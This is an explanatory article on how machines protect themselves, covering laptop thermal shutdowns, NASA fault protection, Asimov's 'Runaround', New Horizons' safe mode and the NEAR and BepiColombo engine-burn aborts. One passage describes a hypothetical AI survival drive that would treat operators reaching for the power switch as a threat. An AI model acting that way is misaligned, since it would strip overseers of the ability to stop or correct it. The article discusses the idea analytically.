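# Spacecraft safe modes, protective shutdowns and machine self-preservation

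## What it means for a machine to protect itself

Many machines have parts or software that protect them from harm. Spacecraft engineers call this fault protection, meaning the hardware, software and procedures by which a machine detects faults in itself and responds to them. Processors, power stations, factory robots and laptops have their own versions. According to Microsoft's support page *What to try if your Surface feels too warm*, a Surface computer that exceeds its maximum operating temperature shuts down at once and shows a thermometer icon. The owner then moves it somewhere cooler, waits at least five minutes and tries turning it on again.

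Hardly anyone is alarmed when a laptop detects a threat to itself and switches off without asking its owner. Yet people who study AI safety commonly worry about AI systems that act to keep themselves running. Both can loosely be described as machines protecting themselves, but the laptop does so by switching off, which partly explains why people don't fear it. The rest of the explanation depends on distinctions that everyday language blurs and that engineers have had to draw with some care.

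### Faults, failures and anomalies

NASA's draft *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), which the agency had not yet approved for use, distinguishes three words that most people treat as synonyms. A failure is the "unacceptable performance of an intended function". A fault is something inside the machine that causes a failure. An anomaly is unexpected performance, whether or not it does harm.

If dust blocks a laptop's fan, the blocked fan is a fault. If the processor then gets too hot to keep running, that is a failure. If the fan is only louder than it was last week and the laptop works as well as ever, that is an anomaly. A failure is not an anomaly if it was expected, as when a spacecraft's cooler runs out of coolant on schedule. Anomalies still deserve attention, because a temperature that slowly rises towards its limit may be an early sign of a fault, or may overheat a neighbouring part.

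A laptop overheating on the dashboard of a parked car has no fault in this sense, because the heat comes from the Sun, which is outside the machine and the designer's control. The laptop still shuts down, because its protective function responds to the temperature regardless of the cause. Under NASA's draft, a spacecraft's emergency response should likewise cover any loss of power or pointing, even one for which engineers cannot think of a cause.

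Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure also depends on the observer. Investigators traced the 2003 breakup of the space shuttle Columbia to an overheated wing, and the overheating to foam that had fallen from the external tank and punched a hole in the wing's leading edge. Most people saw the loss of foam as the cause, but to the tank's designers it was an effect that needed its own explanation. The handbook recommends consistently calling the thing observed the failure and its explanation the fault, because mixing the two words in requirements can leave hidden flaws in a design.

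### From a temperature reading to a shutdown

A monitor is a check that compares a measured value with a limit designers set in advance. A laptop may have several limits for the same sensor. *Generic Thermal Sysfs driver How To* (Thomas and Zhang, 2008), a guide for Linux developers, gives an example with four limits: 60 and 70 °C for fan cooling, 80 °C for slowing the processor, and 100 °C as the critical temperature.

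Monitors rely on sensors, which may produce a single absurd reading, and a machine that reacted to every such reading would be useless. Designers therefore often add persistence, which is how long or how often a value must exceed its limit before the machine responds. NASA's draft mentions "three strike" counters to reduce false alarms. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Fault Protection* (1995), a statement of design practice from the NASA centre behind the Voyager and Galileo probes, is stricter about drastic responses. It requires two independent detections to agree before the machine responds if a bad sensor could cause a false alarm that silences the radio or irreversibly swaps hardware.

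Persistence takes time, however, and a laptop at its critical limit has little to spare. Under Microsoft's guidance for PC makers, the system begins its emergency action as soon as it reaches that limit.

The response is what the machine does once a monitor finds that its limit has been exceeded. A laptop responds in steps. Microsoft distinguishes active cooling, such as running a fan, from passive cooling, in which the operating system reduces the heat the machine produces by slowing the processor, dimming the screen or charging the battery more slowly. If the temperature still climbs, the laptop hibernates, or shuts down where hibernation is not available, usually within a second. Programs get no warning and have no chance to save anything. The hardware has its own, slightly higher temperature limit, at which the machine cuts its power. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory recommends the same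 pattern for spacecraft, starting with the mildest action and keeping the severe ones in reserve.

An override lets people disable or outrank a machine's self-protection. The Linux kernel documentation describes a setting that stops the kernel, the core of the operating system, from acting on temperature limits so that the user's own software can control cooling. People have legitimate reasons to want an override. For example, Brown pointed out in *ACPI*, a note to fellow Linux developers, that a cool computer can cross its critical limit because of an erroneous reading. Brown's remedy was a switch that stopped Linux from acting at its two highest limits.

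Overrides may not work as users expect. By the time Limonciello removed Brown's switch, in a later note also titled *ACPI*, the switch had no code behind it and did nothing, though a workaround for one Gigabyte motherboard had been relying on it. A different option lets users replace the critical limit with their own number, but according to a caution attached to Zhang's change, it may give them a false sense of control. The computer's firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system, controls when temperature changes are reported to Linux, and it may never send a report near the user's chosen limit.

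An override can be too weak to help the owner, or so easy to reach that unauthorised software can use it. Linux, for example, has a testing feature that lets a developer feed the system an invented temperature. The kernel's documentation warns that any program able to flood it with low values can disable thermal protection.

### The machine, the people and the task

A protective function may guard the machine, the people near it or the task it is doing, and often more than one of these, so the term "self-protection" is too narrow. Microsoft's goals for cooling a computer cover all three. Components should stay within temperatures at which they work reliably, surfaces should not become too hot to hold, and the cooling should interfere as little as possible with what the user is doing.

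These aims usually agree. A fan that comes on early is good for the processor, for the user's lap and for the film the user is watching. The aims conflict near the critical limit, where a shutdown protects the processor and the user's lap but destroys any unsaved work. Hibernation avoids that loss by storing the contents of memory before the power goes off. Someone had to decide that protecting the hardware should take priority. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's written rules require its responses to protect the spacecraft's critical functions first, then its performance and supplies, and only after those to avoid disrupting planned activities.

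The main choice is between fail-safe and fail-operational behaviour. A fail-safe machine responds to a fault by stopping in a harmless state, while a fail-operational machine keeps working, perhaps less well than before. The laptop that turns itself off is fail-safe. A laptop that finishes a long calculation at half speed after its fan fails is a modest example of fail-operational behaviour.

Fail-safe design is the simpler of the two, but it works only where a harmless state exists. Switching off a laptop is harmless, but an airliner in mid-flight has no such state, so its controls have to keep working. Whether a spacecraft has one depends on the phase of its mission. In quiet periods, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory wants a faulty craft to put itself in a safe condition, able to receive commands, and to stay there for about two weeks while people on the ground work out what happened. NASA's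 draft describes this as a change of goal, in which the craft temporarily gives up part of its mission to preserve itself. During a critical event, a short phase in which stopping can mean losing the mission, completing the event takes priority over the spacecraft's safety. If a probe has to fire its engine to enter orbit, for example, its fault protection should ensure that the burn is completed.

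Carrying on through a fault is expensive because it generally requires spare hardware, such as five reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft) on a craft that needs three. The supplier and the customer must also agree on what is being bought. According to NASA's draft, suppliers have sometimes priced their work assuming that a simple stop would be enough, while the customer expected a craft that could keep working through a fault during a critical event. They then had to renegotiate the contracts, and costs rose.

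### Asimov's Third Law

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov was working on the same question of priority in the early 1940s. His Three Laws of Robotics rank self-preservation last. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* traces the first formal statement of all three to the story "Runaround", in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding*. The rule against harming people had appeared alone the year before.

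*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942) is about what happens when the ranking does not hold. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are on the sunlit side of Mercury with a failing heat shield, and they will slowly roast unless they get selenium to repair it. Donovan sends Speedy, a new and very expensive robot, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later, Speedy has not come back and is running in circles around the pool.

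Powell works out that Speedy is caught between two of the laws, which in the story act inside a robot's brain as forces of varying strength. The manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in Speedy's model because the robot was too expensive to lose, and Donovan had given the order casually, with no hint that lives depended on it. Near the pool, volcanic gas containing carbon monoxide attacks the iron in Speedy's body, and the danger grows as the robot gets closer. If *P* is the steady pull of the order and *D(r)* is the push of the danger at distance *r* from the pool, Speedy advances when it is far away, where *P* is larger, and retreats when it is close, where *D(r)* is larger. Where *D(r)* = *P* it can do neither, and the points at that distance form the circle. The conflict has also confused Speedy, so it sings scraps of Gilbert and Sullivan and treats the engineers' shouts as a game.

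A firmer order would raise *P*, but Speedy is no longer taking orders. The engineers instead try to change the other side of the equation by throwing jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated, behind the robot. This only shifts the balance point, so Speedy backs away from the gas and drifts back to its circle as the gas disperses. Finally, Powell walks out into sunlight that would kill him within minutes. The First Law outweighs everything else in Speedy, so the robot runs to carry him to shade. The engineers then send it to another pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and it returns in 42 minutes.

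"Runaround" is fiction, so it isn't evidence about real machines, but its design error is believable. Self-preservation is supposed to give way to every order, but in Speedy it gives way only to an order that is strong enough. The manufacturer had strengthened the robot's self-preservation, and Donovan, who had never spoken to the manufacturer, gave his order weakly. The extra self-protection also failed to keep Speedy from harm. By the time the engineers reach it with the acid, it is limping, because it has settled close enough for the gas to corrode its joints.

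Asimov later described his laws as ordinary requirements for any tool. In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he wrote that a robot should meet safety standards "as any other machine should". *Isaac Asimov And The Three Laws* (1981), his guest commentary for the home-computing magazine COMPUTE!, gave the full argument that the laws had been obvious from the start and apply to every tool people use. A knife must be safe, so it has a handle. It must be effective, so it has a sharp edge, provided the edge is safe. It must also be durable, so its maker chooses a tough material, provided the toughness reduces neither safety nor effectiveness. He thought the same order of priorities suited the United States Constitution and a person's diet.

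Read as a requirement for durability, Asimov's Third Law does not imply that a machine wants to survive. A knife has no such wish, and a cutler chooses durable steel because a broken knife is useless. A laptop's protective shutdown serves the same purpose with a sensor and a switch. Asimov ranked effectiveness above durability, but an overheating laptop reverses that order when it interrupts the user's work to save its hardware. Spacecraft designers also put durability first in quiet periods, but they put effectiveness first for an engine burn. The order depends on whether the owner would lose more if the machine stopped or if it broke.

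A survival drive would be a system's general tendency to keep itself running by any available means against any threat, including its own operators. A machine with such a drive would treat both heat and a person reaching for the power switch as dangers to deal with.

Some researchers expect advanced AI to develop a survival drive. They argue that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it is still switched on. How does such a drive differ from an overheating laptop's automatic shutdown? And do AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using tools or controlling equipment, need protection like the laptop's?

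## How safe mode works on a deep-space probe: New Horizons

New Horizons, a NASA probe, flew past Pluto on 14 July 2015 after a journey of nine and a half years. By then a radio signal from Earth took almost four and a half hours to reach it. Bowman (2023), in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*, gives the round trip as 8 hours, 49 minutes and 3 seconds. If controllers had seen a fault in the probe's data, it would already have been more than four hours old, and their response would have taken as long again to arrive.

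Some faults do their damage faster than that. In *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, Morgan (2011) describes a valve on Cassini, a probe that orbited Saturn. If the valve failed to close after Cassini had repressurised its fuel tanks, the pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading got to Earth, even though a signal's round trip between Earth and Cassini took only about three hours.

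*Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* (Morgan, 2005) gives another reason for automatic protection. Without it, someone would have to watch the data around the clock, and time on NASA's Deep Space Network, a set of giant radio dishes in California, Spain and Australia, is expensive. New Horizons spent most of the trip from Jupiter to Pluto in hibernation, running command sequences that could last a year.

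According to both of Morgan's papers, a spacecraft should handle a fault by itself only if people cannot practically do so, or cannot do so in time. People on the ground should fix all other faults. They also have to diagnose every fault and return the craft to normal operation, even when the first response was automatic.

### Rules and macros

The main computer on New Horizons checks the probe's health against a list of rules, which Fountain, Kusnierkiewicz and colleagues (2007) describe in *The New Horizons Spacecraft*. Each rule is a logical expression that can use any measurement on board. When the expression is true a required number of times within a set interval, the rule runs one or more macros, which are stored lists of commands. A macro can switch equipment on or off, change the spacecraft's mode, enable or disable other rules, or start another macro. At launch the probe carried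 126 rules and 132 macros, with room for 512 rules. Engineers have kept changing the macros as the probe has moved outward and they have learned how it behaves.

One rule looks for fuel leaks. The tank holds liquid hydrazine and some helium, whose pressure pushes the fuel out. A fixed lower limit on pressure would be a poor test, because the pressure also drops when the tank cools. The software therefore uses the ideal gas law to calculate a volume:

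*V = nRT / P*

Here *n* is the amount of helium, *R* is a constant, *T* is the temperature and *P* is the pressure. If fuel escapes, the helium expands into the space left behind and *V* rises. The software compares *V* with a reference value that engineers choose to suit the phase of the mission, because ordinary thruster firings also use fuel.

Suppose that engineers have classed a leak as a critical fault. In simplified form, the path from the sensors to a safe state would look like this:

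```
repeat:
    P = tank pressure
    T = tank temperature
    V = n * R * T / P
    leak_suspected = (V - V_reference > LIMIT)

    if leak_suspected was true in K of the last N checks:
        run EARTH_SAFE

EARTH_SAFE:
    spin the craft and point the main dish at Earth
    receive at 7.8 bits per second, transmit at 10
    wait for commands
    if Earth cannot make contact:
        run SUN_SAFE

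SUN_SAFE:
    point the main dish at the Sun
    transmit the "red" beacon tone
    wait for commands
```

Engineers set LIMIT, K and N in advance. K and N determine the persistence, which varies by rule and also screens out odd readings that can occur during commanded turns. The software compares numbers and runs a list of commands, and nothing in the loop represents the value of the probe or the consequences of losing it.

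Many rules have milder results than this one. A macro may correct the fault, or the probe may send a tone to alert operators that something needs their attention.

The rules run on the main computer, so they cannot respond if that computer stops. New Horizons therefore has separate circuits in its power distribution unit that monitor a once-a-second "heartbeat" signal from the computer. If the heartbeat is missing for 180 seconds, the spare computer powers up and takes over. The two computers are in separate electronics boxes, each with its own guidance processor, radio electronics and data recorder. The computer in one box can work with the guidance processor in the other. A few parts have no spare, including the fuel tank, the main dish and the plutonium generator that supplies the electricity.

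### Earth Safe and Sun Safe

In Earth Safe, the first of the probe's two safe states, the probe points its dish at Earth and its radio drops to emergency rates. At 10 bits per second, a kilobyte takes more than 13 minutes to send. To point at Earth, the probe needs working star trackers to determine which way it is facing and an accurate table of positions to work out where Earth is.

Sun Safe is the last resort for when the star trackers have failed, the table is corrupt, or no command has arrived for a long time. Many spacecraft turn towards the Sun to power their solar panels, but New Horizons has none and uses the Sun to find the approximate direction of Earth. From 32 times the Earth–Sun distance, Earth always appears within about 2° of the Sun. The probe's medium-gain antenna, which points the same way as the main dish, works up to 4° off target, so a probe that has lost track of Earth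 can point at the Sun and still receive commands.

Both states draw as much power as a course correction, and more than ordinary cruising, because they need heaters for the thrusters.

### What a safe state must provide

NASA's flight software guidance page *Initialization* collects requirements from several NASA centres. Ames Research Center requires a spacecraft in safe mode to keep a stable temperature and orientation, take in more power than it uses, send a radio signal to Earth and be ready to receive commands. The craft must also preserve vital resources and stay healthy without immediate instructions.

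The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's version is similar, with some practical additions. The radio signal may be intermittent, but its timing must be predictable so that people know when to listen. The laboratory typically allows two weeks, depending on how often ground controllers expect to be in touch, and one missed antenna session should not be an emergency. Fault protection must also keep working in safe mode, because an operator's mistake may have put the craft there, and it should still be able to survive a real fault while it waits.

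The laboratory explains that repairing a fault must also leave the spacecraft in a state that does not threaten the rest of the mission. The threats it lists include "unresponsiveness to operator control", physical stress and the loss of supplies. Being safe therefore includes being open to human control, and a probe that had fixed its own fault and was warm, stable and fully powered would still fail the requirement if it ignored commands.

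On New Horizons, a decoder on the radio card can carry out a small set of critical commands without the main processor, according to Fountain and colleagues. Controllers can use it to reset a computer, switch control to the other one, or turn equipment on and off, even if the software has hung. Morgan notes that operators of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's spacecraft can also enable or disable individual monitors and responses.

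A safe mode can be defective. NASA's guidance cites the investigation into Lewis, a satellite the agency lost in 1997. The investigators blamed a flawed safe mode in the system that controlled the satellite's orientation. The operations team had relied on it without proof that it worked, and had not monitored the satellite closely enough in the first phase of the mission.

### From one unit to the whole spacecraft

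Safe mode stops the mission's work, so designers try to deal with faults at a lower level first. European engineers call fault protection FDIR (fault detection, isolation and recovery) and commonly number the levels of response from 0. Projects define the levels differently, and some add more, but a typical scheme runs as follows.

| Level | Where the response acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inside a single unit | A memory chip corrects a flipped bit |
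| 1 | A unit and its spare | A spare radio amplifier replaces a faulty one |
| 2 | A whole function, such as power | The power system cuts off non-essential equipment |
| 3 | The whole spacecraft | The spare computer takes over and the craft enters safe mode |

Cassini divided fault protection more simply, into protection inside a subsystem and protection for the whole craft. Under the test in Morgan's 2005 paper, a subsystem's own protection handles a fault if the subsystem can recover without affecting the normal operation of any other.

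A short circuit in one of Cassini's three generators would have involved both the power subsystem and the system-wide software. The power subsystem would detect that the voltage had stayed below its limit for the required time. It would then isolate all three generators, cut off non-essential equipment, restore the voltage and switch the essential equipment back on, including the main computer if it had lost power. The system-wide software could examine the generators, reconnect the good ones and put the craft into safe mode only after these steps, because safe mode is a program that cannot run unless the main computer has power.

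To keep fault responses predictable, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's designers assume that only one fault happens at a time, and they treat any further alarms during a response as symptoms of that fault. They also design nearly every response to switch itself off after its last step, so a false alarm cannot keep it running forever.

### When the commands stop coming

The exception is the response to lost commands, which is meant to run forever if necessary. Mission control cannot help a probe that cannot receive commands, even if everything else on board works. The probe also cannot detect the problem directly, because a broken receiver looks the same from on board as a day when mission control sends nothing. Designers therefore use a command-loss timer, a countdown that restarts with every command received. If it reaches zero, the software treats the radio link as failed.

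Cassini's timer ran for several days. Morgan's 2011 chapter sets out what happened if it expired:

1. Cassini switched to a different oscillator in its radio, entered safe mode and pointed its main dish at the Sun. It then waited 15 hours for a command.
2. If none came, it began swapping radio parts for their spares, with a pause of five to seven hours after each group of changes. The pauses were long enough for at least two round trips, so controllers had time to try the new arrangement.
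3. After about 5 days and 20 hours, it switched to its other main computer, which ran through the whole series again.

The swapping and turning served only to let people command Cassini again, and the loop ended when a command got through. Cassini then stayed in the configuration that had worked and restarted the countdown.

The timer can run out when the receiver is working, as happened on Voyager 2 in April 1978. Controllers were busy with a problem on Voyager 1 and sent Voyager 2 no commands for a week. The timer expired, and the craft switched from its working receiver to the spare. The spare had a failed capacitor, so it could not follow the small shifts in radio frequency caused by a spacecraft's motion. The routine then switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good. About a week later the timer expired again and the craft returned to the damaged spare. By then engineers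 had calculated the exact frequency the spare could receive, and their commands got through. Voyager 2 went on to visit four planets using that receiver.

Controllers lost contact with Viking 1, a lander on Mars, in November 1982 after sending it new software for charging its ageing batteries. The update overwrote data that the lander needed to point its antenna, and months of attempts to regain contact failed. A craft with a working radio can still be out of reach if it is facing the wrong way. Cassini's routine switched hardware and also changed the direction of its antenna, and New Horizons enters Sun Safe after a long silence.

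### Ten days from Pluto

On 4 July 2015, ten days before New Horizons reached Pluto, its controllers were sending it the nine-day sequence of commands that would direct every observation of the flyby. They lost contact at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time, according to Sky & Telescope (2015).

Nautilus' *How NASA's Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost*, an excerpt from a 2018 book by the mission's leader, Alan Stern, and the astrobiologist David Grinspoon, recounts the events from inside the control centre. The staff first suspected the ground station in Australia, because ground stations usually cause such problems, but its equipment was fine. The last data from the probe showed that its main computer had been compressing 63 pictures of Pluto while storing the flyby commands. Brian Bauer, the engineer who had written the recovery procedure, suspected that the double load had forced a restart. If so, the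 probe would switch to its backup computer and send a signal after 60 to 90 minutes.

Contact with New Horizons returned at 3:15 p.m., 81 minutes after the silence began. The probe was in safe mode, with its backup computer in charge. NASA later concluded that there had been no hardware or software fault on board. The cause was a timing flaw in the commands that people had sent.

The fault protection had done everything it was designed to do, but the mission was still in trouble because the restart had wiped the flyby commands from the main computer, along with supporting files that the team had been loading since December. The flyby sequence had to start around noon on 7 July. The team had a shortcut for safe-mode entries close to Pluto, but Bowman explains that it was meant for use only after both computers held the sequence in permanent memory. On 4 July the main computer had still been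 storing it.

Bowman's team had expected to need about four days to recover from an unfamiliar fault at that distance, but they had just under three. After allowing for the work on the ground, they had time for only three nine-hour exchanges with the probe, so they planned the recovery in three steps.

The team first had to restore normal communications, which were about 100 times faster than the emergency rate. They sent the commands at about 3:15 a.m. on 5 July and had confirmation by midday. Next they switched the probe back to its main computer, which nobody had ever done in flight, and had confirmation on 6 July. Finally they reloaded the flyby sequence and dozens of supporting files. They tested every step on a replica of the spacecraft's systems before sending it. People slept on desks and office floors. They needed two replicas to finish the tests in time, and had the second only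 because Stern had worried years earlier about depending on one. They finished the work on 7 July with four hours to spare.

Stern had told the team to give up all the observations planned for those three days, but they managed to save the 63 pictures. Nearly all the planned observations had a later equivalent taken from closer in or at higher resolution. The exception was a last, more sensitive search for undiscovered moons, planned for 5 and 6 July. The other searches found none.

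If the same fault had occurred a few days later, the probe would have signaled for help and carried on with its commands, because it switched to a different mode for the flyby, as SpaceNews reported at the time.

### The cost of caution

New Horizons lost three days of work when a scheduling mistake triggered safe mode. Amini, Chien and colleagues (2019) report in *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the 2020 review of priorities in American astronomy, that safe modes block 4% of planned operating time. They call this a lower bound because other anomalies can interrupt work without triggering safe mode.

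The 4% figure comes from *Modeling Spacecraft Safe Mode Events* (Imken and colleagues, 2018). *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) describes the sample as 240 safe-mode entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, an average of about 11 each. The earliest of these spacecraft was Galileo, which NASA launched in 1989. The records came from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, two other NASA centres and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that built New Horizons. The analysis leaves out Galileo's recovery times and any safe modes that followed from one another. Amini and colleagues also had in mind telescopes in Earth orbit, such as Hubble, but the 4% is a rougher guide to those because the sample consists of interplanetary spacecraft.

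Pujari (2018), in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, used the same records to estimate how often safe modes occur and how long they last. Pujari fitted them with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool in reliability engineering, which gives the probability that an event has happened by time *t*:

*F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/θ)^β]*

The scale *θ* lengthens or shortens the typical wait. If the shape *β* is above 1, the event becomes more likely as the wait goes on; if it is below 1, the event becomes less likely. For the time between safe modes, *β* was below 1, so a craft that has gone a long while without a safe mode is less likely to have one tomorrow than a craft that has just recovered. The fitted curve gives about an 80% chance of another safe mode within 400 days. Once a craft is in safe mode, its chance of recovery within 72 hours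 is between 72% and 75%, depending on the version of the model. By this measure, the three-day recovery before Pluto was not unusually long.

The causes are often mundane. Morgan lists Cassini's six safe modes between its launch in 1997 and late 2010. Operators' errors in the command sequences caused two, cosmic rays caused two, an overly sensitive attitude-control setting caused one, and a slight misalignment between two star trackers caused one. Cassini's engineers still had to recover the probe quickly. Once it was orbiting Saturn, it needed three course corrections per orbit, and a two-week pause could have taken it off its planned route. The engineers added a routine that ran an hour after safe mode began and raised Cassini's transmission rate from 5 to 1,896 bits per second, so that they could diagnose the fault sooner.

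Lost time matters even more for a craft with electric engines, which push so gently that they may have to run for weeks or months. Any safe mode during that time interrupts the thrust. Mission planners still use Imken's data to allow for such gaps, as in *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025), which looks for routes that a spacecraft can still complete after an interruption.

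Amini and colleagues would rather prevent some of the interruptions. They estimate that about half of all safe modes might be avoidable if spacecraft could diagnose their own faults and reschedule their work around them. Since 4% of a year is about two weeks, that would give each observatory roughly an extra week of observing a year, or 11 weeks across NASA's fleet. They based the estimate on past records, sorted by how long each safe mode lasted, and it had not been tested on a spacecraft. They also ask NASA to support this kind of software, which several of them work on.

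They call the main obstacle cultural. Engineers prefer designs that have flown before and expect a spacecraft to behave predictably. Fixed rules meet that expectation in a well-understood environment, because engineers know in advance the possible inputs and what each response will do. A spacecraft that diagnosed its own faults and chose its own remedies would need less rescuing, but its operators would find it harder to predict.

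## Engine burns cut short: NEAR in 1998 and BepiColombo in 2026

For most of a mission, a spacecraft that enters safe mode loses only time. An engine burn on arrival, however, has to happen at a particular place. A probe usually approaches a planet too fast for the planet's gravity to capture it, so it fires its engine to slow down. If the engine stops too early, the probe may fly past the planet and continue orbiting the Sun. Safe mode can still maintain power and radio contact, but the probe moves farther from the planet while it waits for commands.

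The dividing line is the escape speed, above which an object leaves a planet for good:

*v = √(2GM / r)*

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the planet's mass and *r* is the distance from its centre. At 635 km above Mercury, the escape speed is about 3.8 km/s. The harm from stopping a burn early depends on the probe's arrival speed and how much of the burn it completed.

### NEAR misses its asteroid

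On 20 December 1998 NASA's NEAR (Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous) probe began the first and largest of four burns planned to take it into orbit around the asteroid Eros. Eros was travelling faster than NEAR, so the probe had to speed up to match it. The burn was meant to last 15 minutes and add 650 m/s. The fullest account is *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), the final report of the board that investigated what went wrong.

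Small thrusters first fired for 200 seconds to push the liquid oxidiser against the outlets of its tank. Then the main engine lit, and the software shut it down within a fraction of a second.

The software had been checking for sideways acceleration, which could mean that the engine or a thruster was pushing the craft off course. Engineers had set the limit at 0.10 m/s². When the engine started, it jolted the craft sideways, probably at more than 0.15 m/s². The software averaged four readings taken 0.01 seconds apart and compared the average with the limit, so a jolt lasting 0.04 seconds was enough to end the burn.

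The engine was working normally, but it started abruptly. It sat on a separate module fixed to the base of the spacecraft, and the structure flexed and passed the jolt on to the accelerometers. The engine's only earlier firing in space, in July 1997, had produced a similar jolt, but nobody had understood what it meant. The Johns Hopkins laboratory that built NEAR also had little experience with this type of engine, which burned fuel and oxidiser from separate tanks. NEAR was the first of the laboratory's 58 spacecraft to have one.

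The abort alone need not have done much harm, because the team had loaded a second burn on board for the next day, in case something they could fix within 24 hours stopped the first. But the command sequence that ran after the abort lacked the commands to switch steering from the thrusters back to the reaction wheels. The board blamed insufficient review and testing. The last internal review of the burn commands, on 7 December, had not included the engineer responsible for the spacecraft as a whole. In a November report, an outside panel had judged NEAR "well on its way to a successful rendezvous", while raising ten issues for the team to address.

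The board pieced together what the spacecraft did next:

| Time after the abort | Event |
|---|---|
| First seconds | Thrusters start turning NEAR by 19° towards its safe orientation, at about 1° per second |
| 24 seconds | The abort commands cut power to the thrusters, and the reaction wheels take over |
| 37 seconds | Earth loses the radio signal |
| About 5 minutes | The solar panels still do not face the Sun, so a rule moves NEAR to its lowest safe mode |
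| 38 minutes | The thrusters begin the first of 15 attempts to remove excess spin |
| 59 minutes | Low voltage triggers a power cut to the data recorder |
| About 8½ hours | The last attempt to remove spin begins |
| 27 hours | Contact returns |

The wheels could not stop such a fast turn, so NEAR overshot the Sun. Its software then detected too much spin and prepared a "momentum dump", in which thrusters fire to take spin out of the wheels and the body of the craft. The first dump might have solved the problem, but the thrusters stayed on for a few seconds after it ended. Because of the missing commands, the software used them to turn the craft back towards the Sun. This set it spinning again, and a second dump began.

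The second dump ran past its limit of 300 seconds, so a protective rule switched control to a spare attitude computer. Although the switch also restored the correct settings, the dumps continued, and the rule switched control back and forth between the two computers. After five switches, the maximum its designers had allowed, the rule stopped intervening. Over the next seven hours, eight more dumps ran with no time limit, and one lasted more than 1,000 seconds. NEAR probably lost most of its fuel in this period.

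The rule that restrained the thrusters by cutting dumps short reached the limit on how many times it could run, but there was no limit on the number of dumps.

Controllers knew none of this at the time. NASA announced that day, in *NEAR Rendezvous Burn Aborted* (1998), that they had lost contact and expected to find the spacecraft in safe mode. They found it in safe mode at 8 p.m. Eastern time on 21 December, too late for the backup burn. NEAR was stable, facing the Sun and fully charged. It had used 29 kg of fuel, enough to change its speed by 96 m/s if the thrusters had all pushed the same way. Because the craft was tumbling, the net change was only 12 m/s. Residue from the fuel had also contaminated its camera's optics.

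Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the fault protection correctly identified the problem, took its programmed actions and kept the battery from running flat. They also concluded that it did not prevent the long struggle that followed and may have made it worse. The power cut erased the recorder's detailed data, so the board spent about six weeks reconstructing the timeline from fragments in other memories.

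The cause of the abort is well established, but the fuel loss has not been fully explained. The investigators ran 128 simulations on a replica of the spacecraft's computers, which matched the first 47 minutes reasonably well. After that, the simulated NEAR recovered quickly, unlike the real one, unless the investigators introduced an additional fault. They found software errors that could have prolonged the real recovery, but not by enough to explain how long it took, and they found no evidence of a hardware fault.

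NEAR flew past Eros on 23 December at a distance of about 4,000 km. The team had prepared a list of pictures to take in case this happened, and the probe took more than 1,000. On 3 January a 24-minute burn added 940 m/s and put the probe on course to catch up with Eros. *NEAR Mission Design* (Dunham, McAdams and Farquhar) reports that the two were almost a million kilometres apart by then. NEAR reached Eros on 14 February 2000, 13 months late, with enough fuel for the original mission but little or no margin. *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance* (Santo, 2002) records that it then spent a year in orbit and returned unprecedented scientific data.

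### BepiColombo reaches Mercury

BepiColombo is a joint mission of the European Space Agency (ESA) and the Japanese space agency, JAXA. It left Earth in October 2018 carrying one orbiter from each agency, and made nine flybys of Earth, Venus and Mercury on its way to Mercury orbit. At 18:24 UTC on 21 November 2026, 635 km above Mercury, four of its thrusters began a burn that should have lasted 37 minutes (Emily B, 2026, *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn*).

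The spacecraft had to turn away from Earth to brake, so controllers had sent the commands in advance and expected to lose contact. When an antenna in Australia picked up the signal again, BepiColombo was in safe mode. *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Ignacio Tanco, ESA's flight operations director, on the mood in the control room: "It was like flipping a switch." The burn had achieved about 77% of the planned change in speed. At midnight UTC, more than five and a half hours after the burn began, the team confirmed that Mercury had captured the craft.

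ESA has published only a brief explanation of the fault. In its first post, it attributed the short burn to "a software issue". In the 23 November entry of *Latest updates* (2026), it said that teams had traced the problem to a "software glitch". GeekRadar's *BepiColombo’s braking burn fell short. Its new orbit takes 17 hours longer* (2026), which draws on a longer ESA statement, places the fault in software involved in pointing the spacecraft and controlling its thrusters. ESA and Airbus, the lead manufacturer, were still investigating on 2 December.

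ESA did not say in its update whether protective software detected a problem and stopped BepiColombo's thrusters, or whether the faulty software stopped them directly and safe mode only followed. It is therefore unclear how closely the case resembles NEAR's.

According to *BepiColombo Reaches Mercury Orbit Despite a Software Glitch* (Faisal, 2026), the burn ended after 28 minutes because a timing mismatch between the guidance software and the thruster controls produced an abnormally strong command, which put the craft into safe mode. If so, the protective software probably ended the burn. But Faisal names no source for the mismatch, and ESA's update mentions neither the mismatch nor the 28 minutes. The duration is plausible, since 28 minutes is about 76% of 37.

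### Why the short burn was enough

BepiColombo could tolerate a shortened burn because it arrived at Mercury slowly. ESA calls this technique "weak stability capture" and says that no mission had used it at another planet before, though some had used it at the Moon. According to GeekRadar, Mercury's gravity could have held BepiColombo temporarily even without the burn, but the spacecraft needed the burn to make the capture last.

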